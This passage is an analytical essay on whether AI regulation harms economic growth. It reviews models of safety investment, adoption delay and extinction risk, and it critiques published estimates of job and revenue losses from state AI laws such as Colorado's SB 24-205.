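In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that Europe's technology sector trails that of the United States for reasons other than regulation, which opponents of regulation often blame. She points to a fragmented market, thin capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and less success in attracting foreign talent. If she is right, the US could adopt stricter digital rules without ending up with a technology sector like Europe's.

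This removes one reason to think that rules do harm, but it doesn't show that they help. Bradford's list also overlaps with regulation. A European startup that faces different rules in each country is harmed by regulation, though more by the differences between the rules than by their strictness. I read the argument as favouring uniform rules, which many opponents of state AI laws also say they want.

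In 1995 Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claas van der Linde went further, arguing that well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate, and that the resulting savings can offset part of the cost of complying, or even exceed it. Economists now distinguish two forms of this Porter hypothesis. In the weak form, a rule leads firms to innovate in ways that help them meet it. In the strong form, those innovations save more than the rule costs, so firms end up more competitive than they would have been without the rule.

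Only the strong form implies faster growth. Under the weak form, engineers might build tools for AI audits when they would otherwise have built something more valuable. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can spur cleaner technology. This supports the weak form and suggests that the harm is modest, but it doesn't establish the strong form. Patent counts, including recent ones from the EU, don't establish it either, because they don't show what the inventors would otherwise have done.

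The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes the strong claim for AI in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), writing that investment flows towards regulated markets and that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The first point is hard to reconcile with White House figures for private AI investment, which are more than nine times as high for the US as for the EU. Tesla did profit from emissions rules, partly by selling credits to other carmakers, but the money it gained from those sales came from its rivals.

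The standard objection to the strong form is that firms don't need a law to make them do something profitable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, offers a reason why AI firms might. In this model, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model cuts their costs but sometimes makes expensive mistakes, like giving bad legal advice about a cancellation. Events then run in order:

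1. The supplier decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each agency over a fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The supplier's training helps every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose, as an invented example, that $1 of training would save each of five agencies 40 cents, or $2 in all. If bargaining gives the supplier 40% of the savings, it earns 80 cents, so it doesn't spend the dollar. A rule that made it spend the dollar would leave the industry as a whole $1 better off. Tsoy finds that a moderate minimum for the supplier can raise the whole industry's profit in this way, but a strict one lowers profit and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

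Safety minimums for the agencies have a less certain effect, because competition already pushes them to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. This is a reason to regulate developers before deployers. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks and AI that upends an industry, so the model fits customer-service chatbots much better than frontier systems.

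Another argument is that uncertainty about rules does more damage than the rules themselves. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) concede that the GDPR probably hurt innovation, but find the evidence that uncertainty hurts it more consistent. They criticise Trump's December 2025 order for adding to the uncertainty. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.

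Medical devices, one of the main examples supporters of regulation use, also weaken their case. The first device in a new category spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the devices that follow it, and clear guidance shortens the wait. But devices only have to wait because they need approval before sale, so here the rule itself creates the uncertainty. The argument that certainty helps growth could also support a lasting ban on AI rules, which would give firms certainty too. Supporters can reply that no such ban would last, since one Congress can't bind the next and a serious accident would bring demands for new law. A moderate statute with support from both parties may well be more stable than having none, but that is a political forecast, which the studies of uncertainty don't test.

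### Rules prevent losses

An AI accident could harm the economy beyond its direct damage by turning the public against the technology, as many people believe Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. A company that cuts corners would bear only part of the cost of such a backlash, because customers and governments would also turn on its more careful rivals. Each company therefore has reason to spend less on preventing accidents than would be best for the industry as a whole.

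Opponents draw a different lesson from the same history. Cochrane wrote that the people who "steered" nuclear power destroyed it, Axios reports. Both accounts could be right if an accident leads to hasty rules and those rules then do the damage. In that case, early, moderate rules could protect the industry, but only if they make accidents less likely or the public more forgiving. Nuclear power was already heavily regulated before Three Mile Island, which should make supporters less confident that early rules would do either.

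To estimate what this insurance is worth, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance over the next decade of an accident that sets AI back by a year, and that such a setback costs 5% of one year's output, as in the earlier example. For the US that is about $1.5 trillion, so the expected loss is $150 billion. A rule that cut the chance by a fifth would be worth $30 billion, far more than a disclosure law costs. But if the rule also delayed all AI by a little over a week, it would cost about as much as it saved. These figures are invented, and a worse accident would justify a longer delay. With numbers close to these, though, preventing a backlash is a good argument only for rules that are cheap and cause little delay.

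### Some lost growth is worth accepting

The last claim needs an argument about how much growth to give up, and economists have built models to work this out. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch only when:

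*extra output now > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of what would then be lost*

Nobody knows at first whether the technology is the disastrous kind, but people learn by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that it is, and that if so, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Sectors where the technology could do little damage should adopt it first, and the most dangerous ones last.

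They also assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors couldn't switch back to the old technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, adoption should be spread over about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should be spread over almost 60. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's power, and a short wait gives up little compared with the much larger gains to come. When the damage is small relative to output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

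Without regulation, firms in the model switch to AI too early, and the wrong sectors may switch first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on AI can't correct the order, so they suggest barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving other sectors free to use it. They see their results as a foundation for the EU AI Act's approach of putting heavier duties on high-risk uses.

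The decades-long waits depend on illustrative inputs. In particular, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years. AI is already better at some tasks, and a ban would give up those gains immediately. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially when they can reverse it.

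Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. This gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows, roughly because a firm that chooses to go slower than the cap is showing caution that also benefits society. The policy is more practical than waiting 40 years, although a regulator would still need to measure scale and work out the right cap. The firm in their model also has no foreign rivals.

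In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but has some chance each year of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their annual consumption of about $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. That is less than the 10% gain in consumption, so the extra year is worth having. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

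As people grow richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when the multiple reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Consumption has to rise 55-fold first if risk aversion is 1, but only by 57% if it is 2.

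Jones also considers a version in which the whole risk comes at once, and calculates the largest risk worth taking. The last two columns of the table below come from that version.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI growth worth having, at 1% risk a year | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-time risk worth taking for 10% growth | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
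| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit anyone. At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 7%. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction would destroy. The best reply to people who would slow AI for safety is therefore that, if AI would cure major diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

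Jones calls the 1% and 2% yearly risks "completely made up," yet raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the model's advice from 40 years of AI to none. The model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on. For example, if AI brought growth of only 0.5% a year, the same reasoning would justify a yearly risk of no more than about 0.08%. Lower forecasts of AI's benefits therefore mean that delay would sacrifice less growth, but also that less risk is justified. Jones adds that delaying AI may be best if the risk can be reduced in the meantime, a possibility the model leaves out.

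Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much spending to reduce the risk would be worthwhile. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's main case assumes a 1% extinction risk over about a decade and that spending could remove half of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is justified in most cases, without counting future generations.

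One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year, far more than any compliance estimate for a frontier law. Much of that spending would itself count as output, so it would reduce consumption more than measured GDP. The weak point is Jones's assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, a number nobody has evidence for. Where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, optimal spending in the model is zero.

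These models assume that a single planner or regulator controls the technology, so Cochrane's objection that the US can't slow AI in China applies to them too. Abiri replies that moving faster doesn't produce a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But if the gap can close that quickly, a country that paused for a year could lose its lead, so the case for accepting slower growth is much stronger if other countries accept it too.

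## How published estimates of lost jobs and output were made

Opponents of AI regulation often cite figures for the economic damage it would do, and many of those figures come from four estimates published between June and November 2025. The publishers were the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group in Colorado; the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida; the US Chamber of Commerce; and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Each group assumed how much harm regulation would do and then calculated the consequences.

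### Colorado: 328 jobs or 40,000

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, aimed to stop AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people. It would have required firms that used AI for such decisions to manage the risks, assess the system's effects every year, tell people that AI was involved and let them appeal. Developers would have had to document their systems' training data and known limits.

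The Common Sense Institute (2025) estimated how this would affect the state's economy using REMI, a model of regional economies. A user starts with a forecast of the state's economy, changes one input, such as an industry's production costs, and runs the model again. Higher costs push up prices, so local firms lose sales to competitors in other states and cut investment and jobs. Their suppliers lose orders, and laid-off workers spend less in local shops. The difference between the two runs is the estimated loss. REMI calculates these knock-on effects, but the user has to decide how much the law would raise costs or reduce investment.

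The institute tried several inputs, with very different results.

| What the institute assumed | Jobs lost in 2030 | GDP lost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in venture investment falls by 17% | 328 | $61 million |
| Growth in venture investment falls by 39.6% | 764 | $143 million |
| Firms' spending on human resources rises by about $99 million | 1,480 | $171 million |
| The technology sector's contribution to growth falls by 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
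| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries | About 40,000 | More than $4 billion |

The 17% comes from a study of venture capital deals in Europe after the GDPR. The institute expected Colorado's GDP to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and venture investment to grow by $292 million with it. Cutting that growth in venture investment by 17% removes about $50 million. The 39.6% is the fall in money raised per deal in the same study. Using it instead makes both the input and the estimated job loss 2.3 times larger, so the result is almost proportional to the assumption.

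The estimate of 328 jobs is arguably too low, because the institute applied the 17% fall only to the growth in venture investment, while the study measured a fall in the deals themselves. Colorado's GDP is about $550 billion, so by the institute's own ratio of venture investment to GDP, the state would get about $5.7 billion of venture investment a year. A 17% cut to that would be nearly $1 billion, and if job losses scaled in proportion, they would be roughly 6,400.

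The institute got from 764 lost jobs to 30,359, about 40 times as many, by applying the 40% to the technology sector's whole contribution to the state's growth. The European study doesn't support this step, because it measured how much money startups raised. The technology sector produces a fifth of Colorado's GDP, and much of that comes from established firms that don't depend on venture deals. The institute gives no evidence that the law would slow those firms by 40%.

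The 40,000 figure, which the Chamber of Commerce later quoted, is based on an assumed 1% rise in production costs in finance, real estate, health care, education, insurance and legal services. The institute called this assumption "highly conservative". It said it chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a minimal burden could do significant harm. If the result is again roughly proportional, a 0.1% rise would eliminate about 4,000 jobs.

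The human resources estimate is a rough check on the 1%. The institute assumed that the law would add 5 to 10% to what firms already spend on technology for hiring and managing staff. At 10%, the cost is $99 million and the loss is 1,480 jobs. At the same rate, the six industries would lose 40,000 jobs only if the law cost them about $2.7 billion a year, or 27 times as much. The law also covered loans, insurance and medical decisions, so it would have cost more than the human resources figure, but the institute doesn't show that it would have cost 27 times as much.

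Even if the 1% is right, some of the 40,000 lost jobs would move to neighbouring states rather than disappear, because REMI counts sales and investment that Colorado loses to those states.

### An assumption that became a projection

In *The $38 Billion Mistake*, a June 2025 brief for the James Madison Institute, Longe estimated that Florida would lose $38 billion of output and about 54,000 jobs a year for a decade under strict AI rules. Longe assumed that red tape would make businesses 1% less efficient and workers less productive, with the largest losses among high earners, and did not estimate the cost of any particular bill. Longe used OG-USA, an open-source model of the US economy, to turn these assumptions into percentage changes, then applied those changes to Florida's expected output.

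The brief's year-by-year figures show much milder damage than Longe describes. Longe presents the losses as cumulative, with 54,000 jobs lost every year and a wage decline that compounds. In the figures, Florida has 64,100 fewer jobs in 2026 than it otherwise would, and the gap narrows to 47,500 by 2035. If the state lost another 54,000 jobs every year, it would be missing 540,000 by then. Wages start 1.3% lower and end 1.6% lower. GDP is 1.90% lower in the first year and 1.98% lower in the tenth, so the effect is almost entirely a one-time drop in output, with little change in growth afterward.

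The assumed harm also looks large next to what economists expect AI to contribute. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecast that AI would raise US GDP by less than 0.1% by the end of 2026 and by 1.5% by 2035. Longe's first-year loss is about twenty times the whole gain forecast for the end of 2026. Rules on AI could reduce GDP by that much only if complying with them were itself very expensive. A 2% loss by 2035 is easier to believe under more optimistic forecasts of AI's effect.

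Two months later, the Common Sense Institute used Longe's figure in an estimate for Colorado. It noted that the Florida estimate was based solely on an assumed 1% drop in productivity, and ran the same assumption through REMI. In November, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity" as a result of Colorado's law. They applied that decline to the whole country and reported a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030.

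Longe assumed the 1% figure, the Common Sense Institute used it as an input to a hypothetical scenario, and the Chamber presented it as the institute's finding. None of the three measured the effect of an AI rule on productivity.

The Chamber's two results also don't fit the assumption behind them. The US has roughly 160 million workers, so losing 713,000 jobs would cut employment by about 0.4%. If each remaining worker also produced 1% less, GDP would fall by about 1.4%. But the Chamber's $53.7 billion estimate is about 0.15% of the GDP that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected for 2030. The Chamber may have applied the 1% to only part of the economy, or phased it in, but Crenshaw and Richards don't explain.

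Their other national estimate, that Colorado-style rules in every state could reduce small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17% and eliminate 92,000 jobs, is harder to defend. If small businesses invested $100 billion a year in AI, a 0.17% cut would be $170 million, or about $1,850 per lost job. In the Common Sense Institute's venture estimate, the ratio is about $150,000 of lost investment per lost job. The Chamber's survey of small businesses also suggests a much bigger effect on AI use than 0.17%, since a third of owners said they would scale back if they faced rules like those in Colorado and California. Owners' predictions are weak evidence, but they at least come from the people who would have to comply.

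### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest figure concerns the federal budget. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates how much the federal government would gain by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. The total has two parts:

- $39 billion from cheaper contracts. Wagener assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use among federal contractors in professional services by 20%, and that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.
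- $561 billion in extra tax revenue, from the growth that AI would bring.

To estimate revenue, Wagener used CBO's GDP forecast as the path without preemption. For the path with preemption, he added Arnon's entire 1.5% gain from AI, spread evenly over ten years. The extra output rises from $47 billion in 2026 to $659 billion in 2035 and totals about $3,244 billion over the decade. The federal government collects about 17.3% of GDP in taxes, so the extra revenue comes to $561 billion.

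So the calculation attributes to preemption everything AI is expected to add to the economy. This is correct only if, without preemption, state laws would stop AI from adding anything to GDP for ten years. Wagener makes a weaker claim in the text, that without preemption AI adoption would probably slow significantly and most of the benefits would arrive after 2035. The contract estimate relies on a still weaker claim, that state laws hold back only some use of AI.

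Arnon's study also includes a very preliminary estimate that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Wagener's figure for preemption alone is 50% larger.

The revenue figure depends directly on how much of AI's gain state laws would hold back.

| Share of AI's gain that state laws hold back | GDP lost, 2026 to 2035 | Federal revenue lost |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (CCIA's calculation) | $3,244 billion | $561 billion |
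| A fifth | $649 billion | $112 billion |
| A tenth | $324 billion | $56 billion |
| A hundredth | $32 billion | $6 billion |

A tenth is an illustration, and no study has measured the true share. But even a tenth would be a large effect for the 33 state laws that Hayden found to bind AI companies, and it would reduce the revenue figure to about $56 billion, or less than $6 billion a year.

### What a one-year delay would cost

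Wagener's yearly figures can also show what a delay would cost. Suppose a rule held back all of AI's contribution to the US economy by one year. In 2026 the economy would get nothing from AI, in 2027 it would get the $47 billion due in 2026, and so on. Each year's loss is that year's gain minus the previous year's gain. Over the decade these differences add up to the gain in the final year:

*total loss by 2035 = AI's gain in 2035 = $659 billion*

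This loss is about 0.18% of the roughly $373 trillion that CBO projected the US would produce over the decade. The estimate doesn't discount later losses, and discounting them at 5% a year would reduce the total to about $495 billion. The method also overstates the loss because the same percentage gain would be worth more dollars a year later, when the economy would be larger. Correcting for that reduces the undiscounted total to about $560 billion. Without either adjustment, a one-month delay would cost about $55 billion.

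A one-year delay to all AI is a much larger effect than anyone has shown for a disclosure law. Yet the economy would lose only about a fifth of the $3,244 billion in lost output that Wagener's calculation implies.

The cost of delay grows in proportion to what AI would add, and Arnon's forecast of that is one of the lower ones. It multiplies the share of GDP that AI affects by the cost savings on the affected work, then allows time for firms to adopt the technology:

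1. About 40% of GDP comes from work that AI could do at least half of.
2. Automating that work will pay off in only 23% of cases, which leaves just under 10% of GDP.
3. Where firms do use AI, it saves about 25% of labour costs now, rising to 40% over the coming decades.

Acemoglu uses the same approach but forecasts a smaller gain, mainly because he counts a task as exposed only if AI could do at least 90% of it. In the first step, he therefore counts 20% of GDP as exposed, compared with Arnon's 40%. Arnon took the savings from studies of tools far weaker than current systems, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and early versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Arnon's forecast also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on research, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

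CBO's newer projections (CBO 2026) already assume that productivity will grow faster as more firms adopt AI. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put the effect on business productivity growth at 0.1 percentage points a year. They also worked through scenarios in which AI adds more. In the mildest, productivity grows another 0.5 points faster, and GDP is about 5% higher after ten years. The table below applies the same delay calculation to this scenario and to the forecasts that Wagener lists. The dollar figures for McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and Vanguard are Wagener's.

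| Forecast or scenario | AI's gain in 2035, and so the cost of a one-year delay by then | Share of the decade's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Arnon | $0.66 trillion | 0.18% |
| Dynan and colleagues, mildest scenario | $2.2 trillion | 0.6% |
| McKinsey | $2.9 trillion | 0.8% |
| Goldman Sachs | $4.5 trillion | 1.2% |
| Vanguard | $5.3 trillion | 1.4% |

At the 45% gain that Aldasoro and colleagues give as their upper figure, a one-year delay would cost almost $20 trillion by 2035, or more than 5% of the decade's output.

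A delay could also cost more than the table shows if the economy never caught up. In Arnon's forecast, it nearly catches up, because AI's boost to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and eventually fades to less than 0.04. A one-year delay would therefore leave output less than 0.04% lower in the long run. If AI instead permanently raised growth by one percentage point, a one-year delay would leave output about 1% lower in every later year.

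The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, they gave a 14% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030, with AI able to run a business as well as a competent chief executive. If that happened, the median economist expected economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% in their general forecast. The economists were very unsure about growth in the rapid case, with a range of 1% to 7%.

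The calculation also assumes that a delay ends. If a rule permanently kept AI out of a field such as medicine, that field's gains would never arrive, and the loss would keep growing with the economy. A delay in one country could also let foreign firms win customers who don't come back. But a rule that held back only the newest models would cause a much smaller loss than the table suggests.

### What the authors could say in reply

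Wagener's best defence is that he used the lowest of the four forecasts he lists. If Goldman Sachs is right that AI will add $4.5 trillion a year, state laws would have to hold back only about 15% of the gain to cost the government $561 billion. He also expects each state to pass two or three more AI laws a year that conflict with other states' laws. These are reasonable arguments for a large number, but they replace one untested assumption with another, that state laws would hold back 15% of AI's gains. His case for the 15% rests on a count of enacted laws, many of which put no duties on AI companies.

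Longe and the Common Sense Institute both call their assumptions conservative, and compliance estimates do miss some losses. A firm that fears a lawsuit may not use AI at all, and the efficiency it gives up won't appear in a compliance budget. The institute also argues that a 1% productivity loss is plausible because published estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth run from 0.1% to 1.5%. But this treats the effect of a law on AI as if it were about as large as the effect of AI itself, the same mistake as in Wagener's revenue estimate.

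All four estimates had to rely on assumptions because no comparable state law had taken effect when they were made. Such estimates are useful when readers can see the assumptions. The Common Sense Institute published its assumptions and a wide range of results. The Chamber then reported the institute's projection of 40,000 lost jobs without mentioning the assumed 1% rise in costs or the estimate of 328 lost jobs.

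None of the four put a value on the rules' possible benefits, such as fewer people wrongly refused a loan or a job. The Common Sense Institute says it mostly left out effects on consumers. The estimates therefore can't show whether a law is worth its cost, even if all their assumptions are right.

### Colorado replaced the law before it took effect

Governor Polis had wanted legislators to simplify SB 24-205 from the start, but in 2025 they only postponed its start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it during the case.

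On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which passed both houses by large majorities. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments, which accounted for much of the expected cost. Firms must instead tell people when an automated system will influence an important decision about them, explain unfavorable decisions, let people correct wrong data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

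The replacement law does not reduce the burden for every firm. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), it removes an exemption for banks and probably covers systems that play a smaller part in a decision. Goodwin also expects firms to keep doing some of the risk assessments that the law no longer requires, so they have evidence to defend against discrimination claims.

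Nobody can check the Common Sense Institute's projections, or the Chamber's national estimates based on Colorado's rules, against what happened, because the law never applied to anyone. Firms may have spent money preparing for it, but the projections covered the costs of obeying it from 2026 onwards.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its costs will be poor evidence about the costs of the old law, which imposed different duties. The state hasn't estimated the new law's costs either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on the Chamber's behalf that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses, and asked for one.

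## Regulation and growth across whole economies

The four estimates of what AI rules would cost all start from an assumed harm. Other economists have tried to measure how much regulation of all kinds has slowed growth, mostly in the United States. Their estimates range from 2 percentage points of growth lost each year to no measurable damage.

### Counting "shall" and "must"

The White House's case for deregulation leans on *The cumulative cost of regulations*, a 2020 study by Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto. (McLaughlin is the economist who compared state AI laws to tollbooths on the Rhine.) They worked in five steps:

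1. They counted the restrictions in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains every federal rule in force. A restriction is a word or phrase that binds somebody, such as "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" or "required".
2. They divided the restrictions among industries with RegData, a database that McLaughlin helped to build. Its software estimates how likely each part of the code is to concern each industry. If a part has 500 restrictions and a 20% chance of concerning trucking, it adds 100 to trucking's total.
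3. They matched these totals with government data on 22 industries for every year from 1977 to 2012.
4. They fitted a model of economic growth to the data, to estimate how restrictions changed each industry's investment.
5. They ran the model again with restrictions frozen at their 1980 level, and compared the result with what had happened.

*The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, the free-market Mercatus Center's short summary of a study it published, estimates that if rules had been frozen, growth would have been about 0.8 percentage points a year faster and the economy about 25% larger by 2012. The difference comes to $4 trillion in 2012, or about $13,000 per person.

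Much of the result depends on the fourth step. In this type of model, an industry grows because its firms invest in knowledge, and knowledge they don't create this year is missing in every later year. If an industry's productivity grows 2% a year and a rule cuts its investment in knowledge by a tenth, growth might fall to 1.8% for as long as the rule lasts. In an older kind of growth model, the same cut would lower the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, so the large result depends a good deal on the choice of model.

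Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, used a simpler measure, the number of pages in the code. After adjusting for changes in typeface and page size, they found that the code grew from 19,335 pages in 1949 to 134,261 in 2005. They compared the page count with US output over time and concluded that the rules added since 1949 had cut growth by about 2 percentage points a year. By that estimate, the US economy would have been about three times as large in 2005 without the added rules.

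In an earlier version of the paper, Dawson and Seater (2008) estimated the loss at about 1 percentage point a year, which left output in 2005 at 56% of what it could have been. The estimate doubled between drafts, which makes it fragile. They also offer regulation as a straightforward explanation for the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, but that decade had two oil shocks, and we can't separate their effects from those of regulation using a single country's history.

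### How the White House uses these numbers

In *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform*, a chapter of the 2026 Economic Report of the President, the president's economists convert the 25% into a gap of about $5.4 trillion for 2012, in 2024 prices. They add that the true loss is probably much larger, because the study leaves out every rule adopted after 2012.

*The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Policies* (2025), from the Council of Economic Advisers, forecasts that deregulation could add up to 0.78 points to annual growth. That is close to the 0.8 points by which Coffey and colleagues found regulation had slowed growth, but the council calculated its figure differently. It started from federal agencies' own cost estimates for the rules they finalised under Biden, which add up to $1.8 trillion over the rules' lifetime. Casey Mulligan, an economist at the University of Chicago,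 thinks agencies miss most of the cost. For every dollar that four of the biggest regulators reported, Mulligan counted another $16. On that basis, the lifetime cost is about $5 trillion. The council converted the two totals into 0.29 and 0.78 points of extra growth a year for 20 years.

For this estimate, the White House council assumed that every dollar of regulatory cost lowers GDP by a dollar and that the rules bring no market benefits. It concedes in a footnote that this is "surely violated in practice", but notes that it also left out any productivity gains from deregulation. It described the range as an upper bound and thought a repeal of every Biden-era rule was unlikely.

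The conversion into growth has a bigger problem. Both ends of the range can be reproduced by dividing the lifetime cost by a single year's GDP of about $30 trillion, which gives 6% and 17%, and then finding the extra annual growth that would make the economy that much larger after 20 years. But $5 trillion is the saving over the whole life of the rules. An economy that grew 0.78 points faster each year would gain about that much in the twentieth year alone, and around $50 trillion over the two decades before discounting. Spread evenly over 20 years, the saving is $250 billion a year. The council's own inputs therefore support a level of GDP roughly 0.8% higher, far less than the effect of 0.78 points of extra growth every year.

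The White House economists don't estimate the effect of AI rules. They describe Biden's 2023 order as a web of restrictions that threatened innovation, and Trump's orders as the remedy. But they praise the GENIUS Act of 2025, which imposed reserve and audit requirements on issuers of stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency), because it ended uncertainty about what the law required.

### Startups, French firms and American states

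Another study using RegData found a very different result. American business has become less dynamic since the 1980s. New establishments fell from 13.7% of the total in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, and firms now create and destroy jobs at a slower rate. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2017, published in *Economic Policy* in 2018), Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested whether federal rules were responsible and found that they had little or no effect. The finding carries some extra weight because Tabarrok is a prominent critic of drug regulation.

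They followed 75 industries from 1999 to 2013 and found that startups, job creation and job destruction did not fall more in industries whose restrictions grew faster. The result held when they allowed two years for rules to take effect, split firms by size, looked only at the ten most active agencies, or traced rules through supply chains, so that a rule on chemicals also counted as a restriction on industries that buy chemicals. In manufacturing, restrictions more than doubled in the five industries with the largest increases and stayed flat in the five with the smallest, but startups followed much the same trend in both groups.

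A null result can mean only that a study was too weak to detect an effect. The study's main estimate is that doubling an industry's restrictions goes with a startup rate about half a point higher, with a margin of error from 1 point lower to 2 points higher. Restrictions nearly doubled between 1980 and 2012, so at the low end of that range, regulation could account for about half of the 2-point fall in the startup rate. The White House economists cite a study by Bailey and Thomas, also built on RegData, that found fewer startups in heavily regulated industries. The two studies used much the same data and reached opposite conclusions, so the choice of method must matter a great deal.

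Goldschlag and Tabarrok don't directly contradict Coffey and colleagues either. They measured the rates at which firms start and close, and they note that a rule, like a tax, can shrink an industry without changing those rates.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examines French rules that apply once a firm reaches 50 employees, such as the duties to create a works council and share profits with staff. Most firms patent more when demand for their exports rises, but firms just under 50 employees increased their patenting much less, presumably because growth would push them over the threshold. From this gap, the three economists estimated that the rules act like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The loss was mainly in small improvements, since a firm with a radical invention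 has reason to grow past the threshold anyway.

This is the most convincing of the designs, because firms with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise much alike. But it covers only one set of labour rules. If productivity growth of 1.5% a year fell in proportion to innovation, it would drop by about 0.08 percentage points.

For a third measure, the OECD paper *Time for a regulatory reset?* (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban, 2025) identifies the tasks in each occupation that consist of complying with rules, such as filling in forms or preparing for inspections, and adds up the pay for them. In 2024, US employers spent 4.2% of their wage bill on such tasks, up from 4.0% in 2012. The 2024 total was $521 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The share ranges from 3.5% in Idaho to nearly 5% in states such as New Jersey.

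Andrews and colleagues compared states between 2012 and 2023 and found that the average rise in compliance work was associated with about 0.5% lower labour productivity and a fall of 0.4 percentage points in young firms' share of employment. Nationally, the extra wages spent on such work since 2012 come to about 0.09% of GDP. The productivity loss is roughly six times as large, so on these figures compliance work reduces output by more than its payroll cost. The loss is still small, and the correlation doesn't show that compliance work caused it, because states whose productivity lagged for other reasons may also have added rules.

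| Study | Regulation it covers | Approximate effect on annual growth |
|---|---|---|
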